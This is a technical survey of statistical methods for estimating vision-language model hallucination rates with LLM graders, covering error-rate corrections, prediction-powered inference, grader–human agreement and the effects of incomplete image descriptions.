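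This grader's estimate matches the true hallucination rate only when the true rate is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 67%. The grader overstates any true rate below 67% and understates any above it. As models improve and hallucinations become rarer, it will overstate the rate by a growing amount.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The correction treats 90% and 80% as exact, but they come from only 140 hallucinated answers and 60 clean ones. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate. With *t* for the true rate, *r* for the observed rate, *se* for sensitivity and *sp* for specificity:

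variance = [*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ answers graded + (1 − *t*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*) ÷ clean answers labelled + *t*² × *se*(1 − *se*) ÷ hallucinated answers labelled] ÷ *J*²

For the better model, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00099, 0.00216 and 0.00001. Dividing their sum by 0.49 gives a variance of 0.0064, and so a standard error of 8 percentage points. The corrected rate of 10% therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 0% to 26%.

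Most of this uncertainty comes from the 60 clean answers used to estimate specificity. Grading an unlimited number of new answers would reduce the margin only from 16 points to 13. Labeling more clean answers would be better. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing labels between clean and hallucinated answers gives a ratio of nearly four to one here, which would cut the margin to about 12 points with the same 200 labels.

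Having people label the new model's own answers would do better. If they labelled all 200 and found 20 hallucinated, the margin would be about 4 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected grader can do better than human labelling alone, assuming that it can grade unlimited answers and that its sensitivity and specificity are equal. By their formula, sensitivity and specificity must both be above about 85% if half the answers are hallucinated, and above about 93% if only 10% are.

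None of the seven judges tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1 mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons.

The correction still improves on the raw rate. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, which used a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, 95% intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals were also reliable on the Chatbot Arena data, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which would leave many comparisons between models undecided.

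### When the error rates differ between models

Human labels for one model can save work on others only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them. Suppose a third model also hallucinates in 10% of its answers, but often mentions background details that the description omits. The grader now passes only 70% of its clean answers, so it flags 36% of all its answers. A correction that still assumes 80% specificity gives:

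(0.36 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 23%

The grader's scores for two equally accurate models differed by 9 points, and the correction widened the gap to 13. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this problem is general. Dividing by J enlarges any mismatch in the error rates, and it does so more when the grader is weaker.

Fiedler's most striking example uses biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, four methods gave these estimates of the gap:

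| Method | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead. The shared correction made this error much larger while still giving an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead, and it overestimated the gap.

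The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, which is close to guessing, and 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

A small measured difference in J between two models doesn't justify using the same correction for both. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead even though the two models were practically tied. When grading image descriptions, HaELM missed far more of LLaVA's hallucinated descriptions than of MiniGPT-4's, so one correction could not have worked for both.

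### Combining a few human labels with many grader labels

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes a common choice between 100 human labels and 5,000 automatic ones. The human labels give an unbiased but imprecise estimate, while the automatic labels give a precise but possibly biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines them:

estimate = human rate in the small sample + λ × (grader's rate in the large set − grader's rate in the small sample)

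Suppose the grader flags 27% of 5,000 answers from the better model. People label 100 other answers from the same model and find 12 hallucinated, and the grader flags 30 of those 100. The small sample seems to contain slightly more flagged answers than usual, so the method lowers the human estimate a little. The weight λ controls by how much:

- With λ = 0, the estimate is the human rate, 12%.
- With λ = 1, it is 12% + (27% − 30%) = 9%.
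- With λ = 0.32, the most precise setting for this grader and a true rate of 10%, it is about 11%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased. But a poorly chosen λ can make the estimate less precise. This grader is wrong on 19% of the better model's answers, and with λ = 1 its mistakes would add more noise than its verdicts remove.

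The gain depends on the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. With a very large graded set, the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of that correlation, according to Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. For the first model, the correlation is 0.69, so 100 human labels combined with the grader's verdicts give as precise an estimate as about 193 human labels alone. The grader saves the least work when hallucinations are rare, and for the better model the correlation falls to 0.47 and the equivalent number of labels to about 129.

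*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. But it needs human labels for answers like the ones being evaluated. With λ = 1, using the 200 labels from the first model to adjust the better model's rate would give 27% + (70% − 69%) = 28%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 10% from the same labels. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason, but it assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both models. Labelling some answers from each model is safer when comparing them.

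*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) divides the data into groups before combining human and grader labels, which helps when the grader is more accurate on some groups than on others. For questions about images, the groups could be counting, colour and object presence. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the grader's error rates from a small human-labelled sample and uses them in a statistical test that controls the risk of false alarms.

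Shen and colleagues use constrained maximum likelihood to estimate the true rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate (1 − specificity), choosing the values that together make all the human and grader labels most probable. They restrict each error rate to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. By default, this is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the rate, given the labels and a neutral starting assumption. For example, if a grader flags 12 of 60 clean answers, the estimated false-alarm rate must lie between roughly 15% and 27%. The range narrows as people add more labels.

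In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods that don't divide the data into groups. That is roughly equivalent to adding ten human labels for every hundred. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

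In return, the method's estimate is somewhat biased if the range excludes the grader's true error rates. Shen and colleagues analysed a simpler version that fixes both rates in advance. When hallucinations are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate distorts this version's estimate far more than an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. If 10% of answers contain hallucinations, the distortion is nine times as large, because there are nine clean answers for every hallucinated one.

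## How closely do graders agree with people?

Published comparisons range from near-perfect agreement to almost none. When the grader had a reference written for the exact question or picture, it agreed with people on 93% to 97% of items. In long conversations graded against general descriptions, the correlation between a grader's scores and human error counts was never higher than 0.33. The percentages look better than they are, because many come from models whose answers were mostly wrong or mostly right. The correlations are imprecise, because they are based on only 50 images per model.

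### Short answers with a reference answer

In 2023, Sun and colleagues checked their MMHal-Bench grader on answers from two models, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and the 80-billion-parameter IDEFICS. The grader was GPT-4, which was given object names and a human-written answer. It agreed with human judgments in 94% of cases on whether a reply contained a hallucination. The paper doesn't give the number of cases or of human judges. If people judged every answer from both models, there were 192 answers and about 12 disagreements.

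GPT-4 found hallucinations in 84% of LLaVA's answers and 61% of IDEFICS's, or about 73% overall. If people found them equally often, a grader that flagged every answer without reading it would have agreed with people about 73% of the time. The agreement expected by chance between two raters who each flag 72.5% of answers is:

0.725² + 0.275² = 0.60

Kappa is then roughly:

(0.94 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.85

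This is an estimate, because Sun and colleagues publish neither kappa nor the human rate, but it suggests the agreement was real and strong.

The 94% agreement also leaves the grader's specificity uncertain. GPT-4 passed about 52 of the 192 answers. If all 12 disagreements were false alarms, people judged 64 answers clean and GPT-4's specificity was 81%. If all 12 were misses, its specificity was 100%. The difference mattered little for models that hallucinated in most of their answers. But for a model that hallucinates in 10% of its answers, a grader with perfect sensitivity and 81% specificity would flag 27% of them.

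*HALP*, which trains small classifiers to predict hallucinations from a model's internal activations, also uses GPT-4 to label answers. GPT-4 is given the question, the reference answer and the reply, but not the image. Three experts independently labelled 200 examples, and their agreement was 0.89 by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters). GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97% of the examples.

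Across the full set of 10,000 questions, two thirds of them yes/no, the eight models hallucinated about 11% of the time, so a grader that passed every answer would be right about 89% of the time. If the 200 examples had the same hallucination rate, GPT-4's kappa was about 0.84, almost the same as the estimate for MMHal-Bench. GPT-4 would have flagged about 22 answers and disagreed with the experts on six. If all six were false alarms, more than a quarter of its flags were wrong, and if all six were misses, it overlooked 6 of about 28 hallucinations.

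Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HALLUSIONBENCH*, wrote 1,129 yes/no questions about charts, maps, optical illusions and other pictures, and edited many of the pictures to change the correct answer. GPT-4 reads the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and marks the reply correct, incorrect or unclear. Its marks varied from run to run even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness, so Guan and colleagues averaged three runs. People also marked the replies of two models:

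| Share fully correct | GPT-4V, marked by people | GPT-4V, marked by GPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5, marked by people | LLaVA-1.5, marked by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 67.6% | 65.3% | 47.1% | 46.9% |
| Questions, across all versions of the picture | 31.4% | 28.8% | 9.5% | 10.6% |
| Pictures, across all their questions | 44.2% | 39.9% | 25.4% | 24.9% |

Guan and colleagues call the differences negligible, which is reasonable for single replies. But similar totals don't show that GPT-4 and the human markers agreed on each reply, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4 accepted slightly fewer of LLaVA-1.5's replies than people did, yet it marked more questions as answered correctly on every version of the picture. It must therefore have rejected some replies that people accepted and accepted others that people rejected.

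The stricter measures also magnify marking errors, because one wrong mark can change the result for a whole group of answers. GPT-4V got some but not all of the questions right on 38% of the pictures according to GPT-4's marks, and on 33% according to human marks.

### Full descriptions with a verified reference

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested a grader on longer text. Five models described 209 visual puzzles as if to someone who couldn't see them, including every panel and answer option. GPT-5.2 then marked each description correct or incorrect. It had both the picture and a reference description that people had verified, so the test doesn't show how well a text-only grader would do.

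People labelled all 1,045 descriptions by the same criterion. The judge agreed with them on 92.8%, and the paper gives a kappa of 0.86. (The pass rates in the paper imply a slightly lower value, about 0.84.) Agreement varied by model:

| Answering model | Descriptions the judge passed | Agreement with people | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 12% | 97.1% | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62% | 89.0% | 0.77 |
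| GPT-4o | 92% | 92.3% | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 93.8% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 91.9% | 0.69 |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that people passed the same share of each model's descriptions as the judge did. The result for GPT-4o is the most worrying. The judge failed 16 of GPT-4o's 209 descriptions, and its verdict differed from people's on 16 of the 209. If people also failed 16, they passed half of the descriptions that the judge failed, and a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them just as often.

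Pooling the models' descriptions hides this. LLaVA-1.6 nearly always failed and three of the other models usually succeeded, so a judge could score well largely by telling weak models from strong ones. Kappa is therefore higher for all the descriptions together than for four of the five models separately.

GPT-5.2 had also drafted the reference descriptions, which might have biased its verdicts. To check, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, label the same descriptions without seeing GPT-5.2's labels. The two judges agreed on 97.4% of them, so drafting the references probably didn't affect GPT-5.2's verdicts much.

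However, GPT-5.2 agreed with Claude more often than it agreed with people. It differed from the human labels on about 75 descriptions and from Claude on about 27, so Claude gave the same label as GPT-5.2 on at least 48 of the 75. The human labels may have been wrong in some of these cases, but a second judge is clearly not an independent substitute for them.

### Long conversations

Li and colleagues compared several graders with the number of errors that people marked in each CEDI conversation, using 50 images for each of four models. For their own scene-graph grader, they used the part of the graph distance that measures only what the model added. They tested CHAIR in two forms, as the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the picture and as the number of absent objects. They also reversed the MMHal-Bench ratings so that a higher score means more hallucination. A perfect grader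 would therefore have a correlation of 1 for every model:

| Grader | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene-graph grader | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| MMHal rating | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| CHAIR, number | 0.06 | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.24 |
| CHAIR, share | −0.05 | 0.04 | −0.29 | −0.32 |

Even a correlation of 0.33 is weak, because it means the grader's scores account for about 11% of the variation in the human counts. With 50 images, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about 0.06 to 0.56. The interval for the correlation of 0.22 is −0.06 to 0.47.

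Li and colleagues conclude that the scene-graph grader gives the most consistent signal. The evidence is fairly good that it does better than CHAIR, but weak that it does better than the MMHal rating. If we treat the four models as independent samples, the average correlation is about 0.30 for the scene-graph grader (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), 0.20 for the MMHal rating (0.06 to 0.33), and −0.16 for CHAIR's share (−0.29 to −0.02). Another set of images could easily reverse the order of the scene-graph grader and the MMHal rating.

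Dividing by the number of objects mentioned can make CHAIR correlate negatively with the number of errors people count. Suppose one conversation mentions 50 objects, 10 of them hallucinated, and another mentions 10, three of them hallucinated. People count more errors in the first, but the second has the worse CHAIR score, 30% against 20%. Using the number of hallucinated objects instead avoids this problem. It raised the correlation for LLaVA-1.5 from 0.04 to 0.32 but did not help much with Qwen3-VL-8B or OPERA. Li and colleagues suggest that the errors in those two cases concern attributes and relations, which CHAIR can't detect.

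Response length may also inflate the scene-graph grader's correlation with human counts. The grader's distance is a total, like the human count, and both tend to grow as a model writes more. A word count might therefore correlate with the human counts too, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline.

The MMHal rating scale doesn't distinguish a response with one error from a response with ten, so even someone who applied it perfectly might produce ratings that correlate weakly with the number of errors.

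Li and colleagues also ran the graders three times on the same 20 samples. The standard deviation between runs was 0.4% of the average score for the scene-graph distance, 2% for HaELM and 6% for the MMHal rating. So the scene-graph grader gives almost the same score each time, but that score is only weakly related to what people find. Yan and colleagues measure a benchmark's reliability (whether repeated runs give consistent results) separately from its validity (whether its results match human evaluation). They report that some hallucination benchmarks may fall short on one or the other.

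### Why the results differ so much

The studies that compared individual items differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Sample | What the grader had | What it produced | Kappa or correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Replies from two models, probably up to 192 | Object names and a reference answer | A yes/no verdict | About 0.85 (estimate) |
| *HALP* | 200 replies | A reference answer | A yes/no verdict | About 0.84 (estimate) |
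| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 1,045 descriptions | A verified description and the image | A yes/no verdict | 0.86 |
| Li and colleagues | 50 conversations from each of four models | Annotations of the picture | A score for the conversation | −0.32 to 0.33 |

For yes/no labels, kappa equals the correlation when both raters flag the same share of answers. This makes 0.85 and 0.33 roughly comparable, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain the gap between them.

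#### A verdict or a count

Asking graders for a count of errors instead of a verdict makes the task harder, because they have to distinguish a conversation with six errors from one with ten. People found an error in every CEDI conversation from the three models with published human error rates, so a grader that always answered "hallucinated" would have agreed with them 100% of the time.

Agreement can be low even when a grader gives a yes/no verdict. HaELM and GPT-3.5, working from captions, agreed with annotators on only 61% and 64% of descriptions, though both were weaker models than GPT-4.

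#### Errors in the human labels

People also likely count errors somewhat inconsistently, but probably not enough to explain the gap. By a rough calculation, if the grader's scores really correlated at 0.85 with the true number of errors, two annotators' counts would have to correlate with each other at only (0.33 ÷ 0.85)² = 0.15 for the observed correlation to fall to 0.33.

People agree less often when they judge open-ended replies. To collect preferences for training their model, Sun and colleagues asked labellers to choose the reply with fewer hallucinations from each pair, or the more helpful one if they tied. The labellers agreed 69% of the time.

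#### Length

A conversation in Li and colleagues' human-marked data contains roughly 17 to 24 sentences from the model, so the grader has many more chances to make a mistake. This alone needn't lower the correlation, because independent mistakes partly cancel out when the verdicts are added up. If a grader judges every claim with the same accuracy and its mistakes are independent, its total correlates with the true total as well as its verdicts on single claims correlate with the true verdicts.

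Under these assumptions, a correlation of 0.33 would mean that the grader is poor at judging single claims. For example, if a quarter of the claims were false, it might catch half of those and wrongly flag 17% of the true ones. The VRIQ judge also had to check a lot of detail in each description, and it usually agreed with people. But it only had to decide whether the whole description was acceptable, and it could ignore small omissions.

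#### Averages and single items

Average scores can agree with people's judgments even when scores for single conversations don't. For each of the three models with published error rates, people marked the fewest errors in captions, more in conversations with the simpler examiner, and the most in CEDI conversations. Li and colleagues' automatic results follow the same order, though they come from a partly different set of models. CHAIR's share rises from 29% for captions to 44% with the simpler examiner and 49% with CEDI, even though it correlates negatively with the human counts within most models.

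This agreement depends on how we count the errors people found. Per 1,000 characters, people found no more errors in conversations with the simpler examiner than in captions. CHAIR's share and the MMHal rating aren't simple error totals either, but both put the simpler examiner above captions.

An average can also get the direction of a difference right and its size wrong. Three people compared replies from LLaVA models with and without Sun and colleagues' preference training. The average MMHal-Bench ratings for the same models can be set beside their votes:

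| Model size | Better with training | Better without | Tie | Rise in average GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 35 | 20 | 41 | 0.29 |
| 13 billion parameters | 49 | 11 | 36 | 0.10 |

People's votes and GPT-4's ratings both favoured the trained models, but the votes showed a larger improvement in the bigger model, while the ratings showed a larger improvement in the smaller one. People voted for the better reply overall, so some of this difference may come from qualities that the ratings don't measure.

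#### A reference answer or a general description

Agreement probably depends most on the reference. If the question is how many cats there are and the reference answer is two, the grader only has to compare two short texts, because whoever wrote the reference has already looked at the picture and decided what matters. In a CEDI conversation, the grader has to compare everything the model mentions with an annotation written without the conversation's questions in mind.

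The conversational format doesn't seem to prevent graders from agreeing with people. In *MM-Snowball*, GPT-5 graded with a reference answer for every turn, and its correlation with human experts was above 0.85.

A reference may also help people agree with one another. The experts in *HALP* reached a kappa of 0.89 on mostly closed questions. Mickus and colleagues' annotators, who had no reference, reached an alpha of 0.41 on randomly chosen replies to harder questions.

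None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reference, because they also differ in their questions, answers and judging models. A direct test would have one grader judge the same replies twice, once with a reference answer and once with a general description, and would compare both sets of verdicts with the same human labels.

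## What happens when the image description is incomplete or wrong?

No description covers everything in a photograph, so a text-only grader regularly has to judge claims that its description neither supports nor contradicts. If the grader treats whatever the description omits as absent, it will flag true details as hallucinations. If it flags only contradictions, it will miss invented objects, such as a cat that isn't in the photograph, because descriptions almost never list what is absent.

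Suppose an answer contains ten claims. Nine are true, and one, that there is a cat on the windowsill, is invented. The description covers six of the nine true claims and doesn't mention a cat.

| Rule | Claims flagged | True claims flagged | Inventions missed | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: flag anything the description doesn't support | 4 | 3 | 0 | 40% |
| Lenient: flag only contradictions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

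The actual error rate is 10%, so both rules are far off. The strict rule also gets less reliable as models improve. If *h* is the share of claims that are invented and *c* is the share of true claims that the description covers, then:

share of strict flags that are right = *h* ÷ [*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*)]

In this example, the result is 25%. For at least half of the flags to be right, the description would have to cover 89% of the true claims. If only 5% of claims were invented, it would have to cover 95%.

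The lenient rule catches errors that replace a true detail, such as a red SUV where the description has a black one, but it misses invented details that don't contradict the description. The fill-in-the-blank test in *Omni-Captioner* (2025), for detailed captions of recordings with picture and sound, has the same gap. *Omni-Captioner* reports that the test catches wrong information about details that are present, but that wholly invented content is hard to measure because a detail missing from the reference may really be in the recording. This gap is serious for conversations about images, since most of the errors that people marked in CEDI were invented objects.

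### The dog on the beach

The MMHal-Bench prompt applies both rules in one worked example. The picture shows a dog under a yellow umbrella on a beach. The human-written answer also mentions a rope, some people in the background and a clear blue sky. The reply being graded adds that the dog is brown, that it is near the water and that the sun is shining, none of which appears in the human-written answer or the object list. The example's verdict flags "near the water", on the grounds that the image contains no water, and accepts the other two details.

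A reader can fairly infer sunshine from a clear sky, but a beach suggests water at least as strongly, and nothing in the text suggests that the dog is brown. Sun and colleagues could see from the photograph that there was no water, but GPT-4 can't see the photograph, so the example teaches it to treat water as absent when the human-written answer doesn't mention it. An example about a panda on a branch has the same problem. Its explanation accepts the reply partly because the reply doesn't claim that the panda is eating bamboo, although the human-written answer leaves open whether the panda is eating.

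A sensible principle could still justify the verdict about the water. An omission is strong evidence of absence if the writer would almost certainly have mentioned the thing. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true before the grader consults the description, and *m* the probability that the writer would mention the detail if it were there. If writers never mention absent things, then:

probability that an unmentioned claim is true = *p*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)]

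Suppose that water and sunshine each start with a 70% probability of being in the image, and the description mentions neither. A detailed description of a beach would probably mention the sea, so *m* might be 95% for water, and the probability of water falls to 10%. If *m* is 20% for sunshine, its probability falls only to 65%. A grader could reasonably flag a claim about water and accept one about sunshine.

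To do this, GPT-4 would have to guess how thorough the writer was. In their prompt, Sun and colleagues tell GPT-4 that the human-written answer may be incomplete and that it should be "a bit more cautious", but they don't say whether that means flagging less. They report 94% agreement with people for the whole prompt, which doesn't show whether the request for caution helps.

### A third verdict for unmentioned claims

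A grader can put claims that the description doesn't mention in a separate category instead of having to judge them right or wrong. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for long captions of 198 images, using a detailed human caption of each image as the reference. A language model split the reference into claims. A text-only judge then looked for each claim in the generated caption and marked it supported, contradicted or missing. Sentences in the generated caption that matched no reference claim were counted as "generic".

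The judge was good at comparing the two texts. On 347 verdicts, its kappa with human labels was 0.89. Volunteers then compared samples of the flagged and leftover sentences with the images themselves:

| Sentences checked | Result |
|---|---|
| 150 that contradicted the reference, from six models | 139 wrong, 3 correct, 8 unclear |
| About 100 leftover sentences near the ends of captions, from Qwen3-VL-4B | 88% filler, 8% correct, 4% wrong |

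Sentences that contradicted a detailed description were therefore nearly always real errors. The remaining sentences were mostly remarks about things like atmosphere. Two thirds of those that did make a checkable claim were correct, but the strict rule would have flagged them all.

A third verdict also shows how uncertain the error rate is. In the last quarter of Qwen3-VL-4B's captions, 30% of sentences contradicted the reference and 41% were left over. From these labels alone, the share of sentences with errors could be about 30% to 71%. The volunteers' check suggests that it is near the bottom of that range, because errors in 4% of the leftover sentences would add less than two percentage points. A small human check of unmentioned claims can therefore be much more useful than a new rule for handling them.

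This estimate is best treated as a minimum for two reasons. The volunteers checked only some of the leftover sentences, and those may not be typical. The method also counts a sentence as supported if any part of it matches the reference, so it would miss an invented cat in an otherwise true sentence.

The treatment of leftover sentences can even reverse the order of two models. Hu and colleagues give these shares for the last quarter of each caption, weighted by the kind of detail involved:

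| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41% | 38% | 20% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15% | 34% | 52% |

LLaVA-1.5 looks slightly better if only contradictions count as hallucinations (34% against 38%), but much worse if leftover sentences count too (85% against 59%). If most of its leftover text is filler, the second comparison mainly measures vagueness.

Strict grading can also penalize a model for correctly describing more than the reference caption does. *Describe Anything* (2025) introduces DAM, a model that describes a chosen object or region in detail. DAM scored only 2.58 for avoiding hallucination on a video benchmark, but the researchers found that it often gave correct details missing from the reference caption. A model that reports very little can score higher because it gives a strict grader little to flag. Elysium-7B had the best hallucination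 score in the comparison, 3.59, but scored only 0.30 for describing appearance, compared with DAM's 3.30.

### Vague labels, missing facts and wrong references

Some descriptions mention a thing too vaguely to settle a claim about it. The object list for the beach photograph includes both "mammal" and "dog", which are presumably the same animal. In the MMHal-Bench example about air pollution, the list has "tower" for what the human-written answer calls a smokestack, so a grader with only that list would find no smokestack.

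Li and colleagues match synonyms in CEDI, which solves part of this problem. But a broad label cannot confirm a narrower claim. If the annotation lists a vehicle and the model mentions an ambulance, the ambulance is still not mentioned in the annotation.

Missing counts and text are harder to work around. If the scene graph records the sign that forbids parking from 8 am to 2 pm only as "sign", the strict rule flags both the correct hours and false ones, and the lenient rule accepts both. Someone has to add the hours to the description, because rewording the prompt can't give the grader the information it needs to tell the two answers apart.

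Allowing inference can also let hallucinations through. *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026) tells its grader to accept claims that follow by "a reasonable inference" and not to penalize omissions. The grader can then accept the sunshine on the beach, but it could also reasonably infer water when the image shows none. Vision-language models tend to invent objects that often appear alongside those in the image, which is why the hardest version of POPE asks about them.

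Mickus and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is "more specific than it should be, given the provided image". Their annotators can apply this rule because they see the image, but a text-only grader can't check how specific the image allows an answer to be.

A wrong description does more damage than an incomplete one, because it can make true claims look like contradictions and make false claims that repeat its errors look supported. Hu and colleagues checked for both effects and found them to be small. Three of the 150 contradictions they checked were correct statements that conflicted with the reference. Of 150 claims marked as supported in another model's captions, volunteers confirmed 142 and could not clearly confirm the other eight. But these references were detailed captions written by people, and hastier annotations probably contain more mistakes.

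If a model writes the description, its hallucinations can become part of the reference. An answer that repeats the same mistake will then pass, while one that describes the image correctly will fail. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) limits this risk in its reinforcement learning stage, which trains a model by rewarding better captions. It uses reference captions written by Gemini 3 Pro only to find points of disagreement, which a judge then checks against the image.

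### RefoMB: a description of 700 words

*RLAIF-V* (2024), which presents a way to train vision-language models on feedback from other models, argues that GPT-4 graders diverge from human judgment because benchmarks such as MMHal-Bench and the original LLaVA benchmark give them incomplete information about the image. It proposes a benchmark called RefoMB, whose descriptions are meant to cover nearly everything in the picture.

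RefoMB has 120 images with three instructions each. The *RLAIF-V* team produced the descriptions in several steps:

1. GPT-4V described each image in response to six prompts, covering matters such as composition, events, background and individual objects.
2. GPT-4 merged the results into one draft.
3. Human annotators added details and corrected errors.
4. At least two graduate students verified each description.

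Every description went through at least three rounds of changes, and the final versions average 706 words. To grade a reply, GPT-4 reads the description and compares the reply with one by GPT-4V. It judges trustworthiness by the number of hallucinations and also considers helpfulness.

The team then sampled 100 comparisons between pairs of replies from each benchmark, using six models. For MMHal-Bench, the reply with the higher rating counted as the winner. A human annotator marked whether each verdict was right:

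| Benchmark | Wins / losses / ties | Verdicts the annotator agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench | 38 / 28 / 34 | 85 of 100 |
| RefoMB | 45 / 46 / 9 | 96 of 100 |

If the sampled comparisons are independent, the gain of 11 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 19, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two benchmarks differ in more than their descriptions. They use different questions, and RefoMB compares two replies directly while MMHal-Bench rates each one separately. MMHal-Bench's seven-point scale also produced 34 ties. An annotator who preferred one of the tied replies would have disagreed with the verdict, so ties alone could account for all 15 disagreements.

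The annotator also saw each verdict before judging it, which probably raised agreement on both benchmarks. The 85% isn't comparable with Sun and colleagues' 94%, which was for the simpler question of whether a single reply contained a hallucination.

RefoMB also risks favouring GPT-4V, which wrote the first drafts and supplies the replies that other models' replies are compared with. The team reports that GPT-4V hallucinates significantly. Any errors that the human checks missed could count in favour of GPT-4V's replies and against a competitor that interpreted the picture correctly. The drafting prompts also allowed reasonable inferences, and one asked for speculation about the causes and consequences of events. If the annotators left such speculation in, a grader may treat it as fact.

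Even so, RefoMB's general approach is sound. Longer descriptions that people check several times leave fewer claims unmentioned, and the high agreement is at least consistent with that. The main obstacle is the labour, which helps explain why the benchmark has only 120 images.

### Cheaper ways to fill the gaps

Merging existing captions takes little work, but the result can still be incomplete. If each of five writers had an independent 20% chance of mentioning a detail, all five would omit it about a third of the time. Real captions would leave out more, because people tend to mention the same prominent things. Captions can also conflict, for example when one describes a vehicle as an SUV and another describes it as a van, and a language model that merges them without the image can't determine which is right. RefoMB also merges several descriptions, but its results don't separate the effect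 of merging from that of the human corrections that followed.

Scene graphs can be made denser by hand or by machine. Li and colleagues used both handmade and automatically built graphs, the latter for 500 images, partly to depend less on human annotation. Their scores are still ambiguous. On images from COCO, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B covered nearly the same share of the annotated content (35% and 36%), but Qwen's answers were more than twice as far from the graphs (a distance of 131 against 61). Since the two models left out similar amounts, most of the gap probably comes from things that Qwen added. Some of these were presumably inventions and others true details that the graphs lacked, but the distance counts both the same. A test of denser graphs would have to grade the same answers against a sparse graph and a dense one, and compare both results with human labels.

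A benchmark can also specify which details are absent. DLC-Bench, which accompanies *Describe Anything*, has 892 manually verified questions about marked regions of images. Some ask about details that a good description should include, and others about plausible details that the region lacks. A language model reads the description and answers the questions. The description gains a point for leaving out an absent detail and loses credit for including it. It can gain the point only if it identifies the object correctly, since otherwise a description of something else would score well.

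GPT-4o scored 79.6% on the questions about absent details and 43.4% on those about details that were present. Given a list of details absent from the image, a text-only grader can flag an invented cat without also flagging every true detail that the annotators left out. However, it can catch only the inventions that the list's writers thought to include.

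## What mistakes does the judging model itself make?

The language model that compares an answer with a description of the image can reach the wrong verdict even when the description is complete and correct. It may accept a false statement because the right words appear in it, or change its verdict when asked again. Researchers have measured many of these mistakes only on related tasks, such as choosing the better of two answers about a picture. Those studies identify mistakes a hallucination grader can make, but they don't measure how often it makes them.

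### Different verdicts on the same answer

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different verdicts. Li and colleagues ran the MMHal grader and HaELM three times on 20 samples. Averaged over four answering models, the MMHal score was 33.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the HaELM score was 63.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. On their MMHal scale, 0% is best and 100% is worst.

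The MMHal grader's scale probably adds to the variation in its scores. If the judge's decision on one borderline claim changes, a conversation's rating can drop from 4 to 1, which moves the average of 20 conversations by 2.5 points. In CEDI's scene-graph grader, the same change would alter an edit distance of about 90 by only one or two edits.

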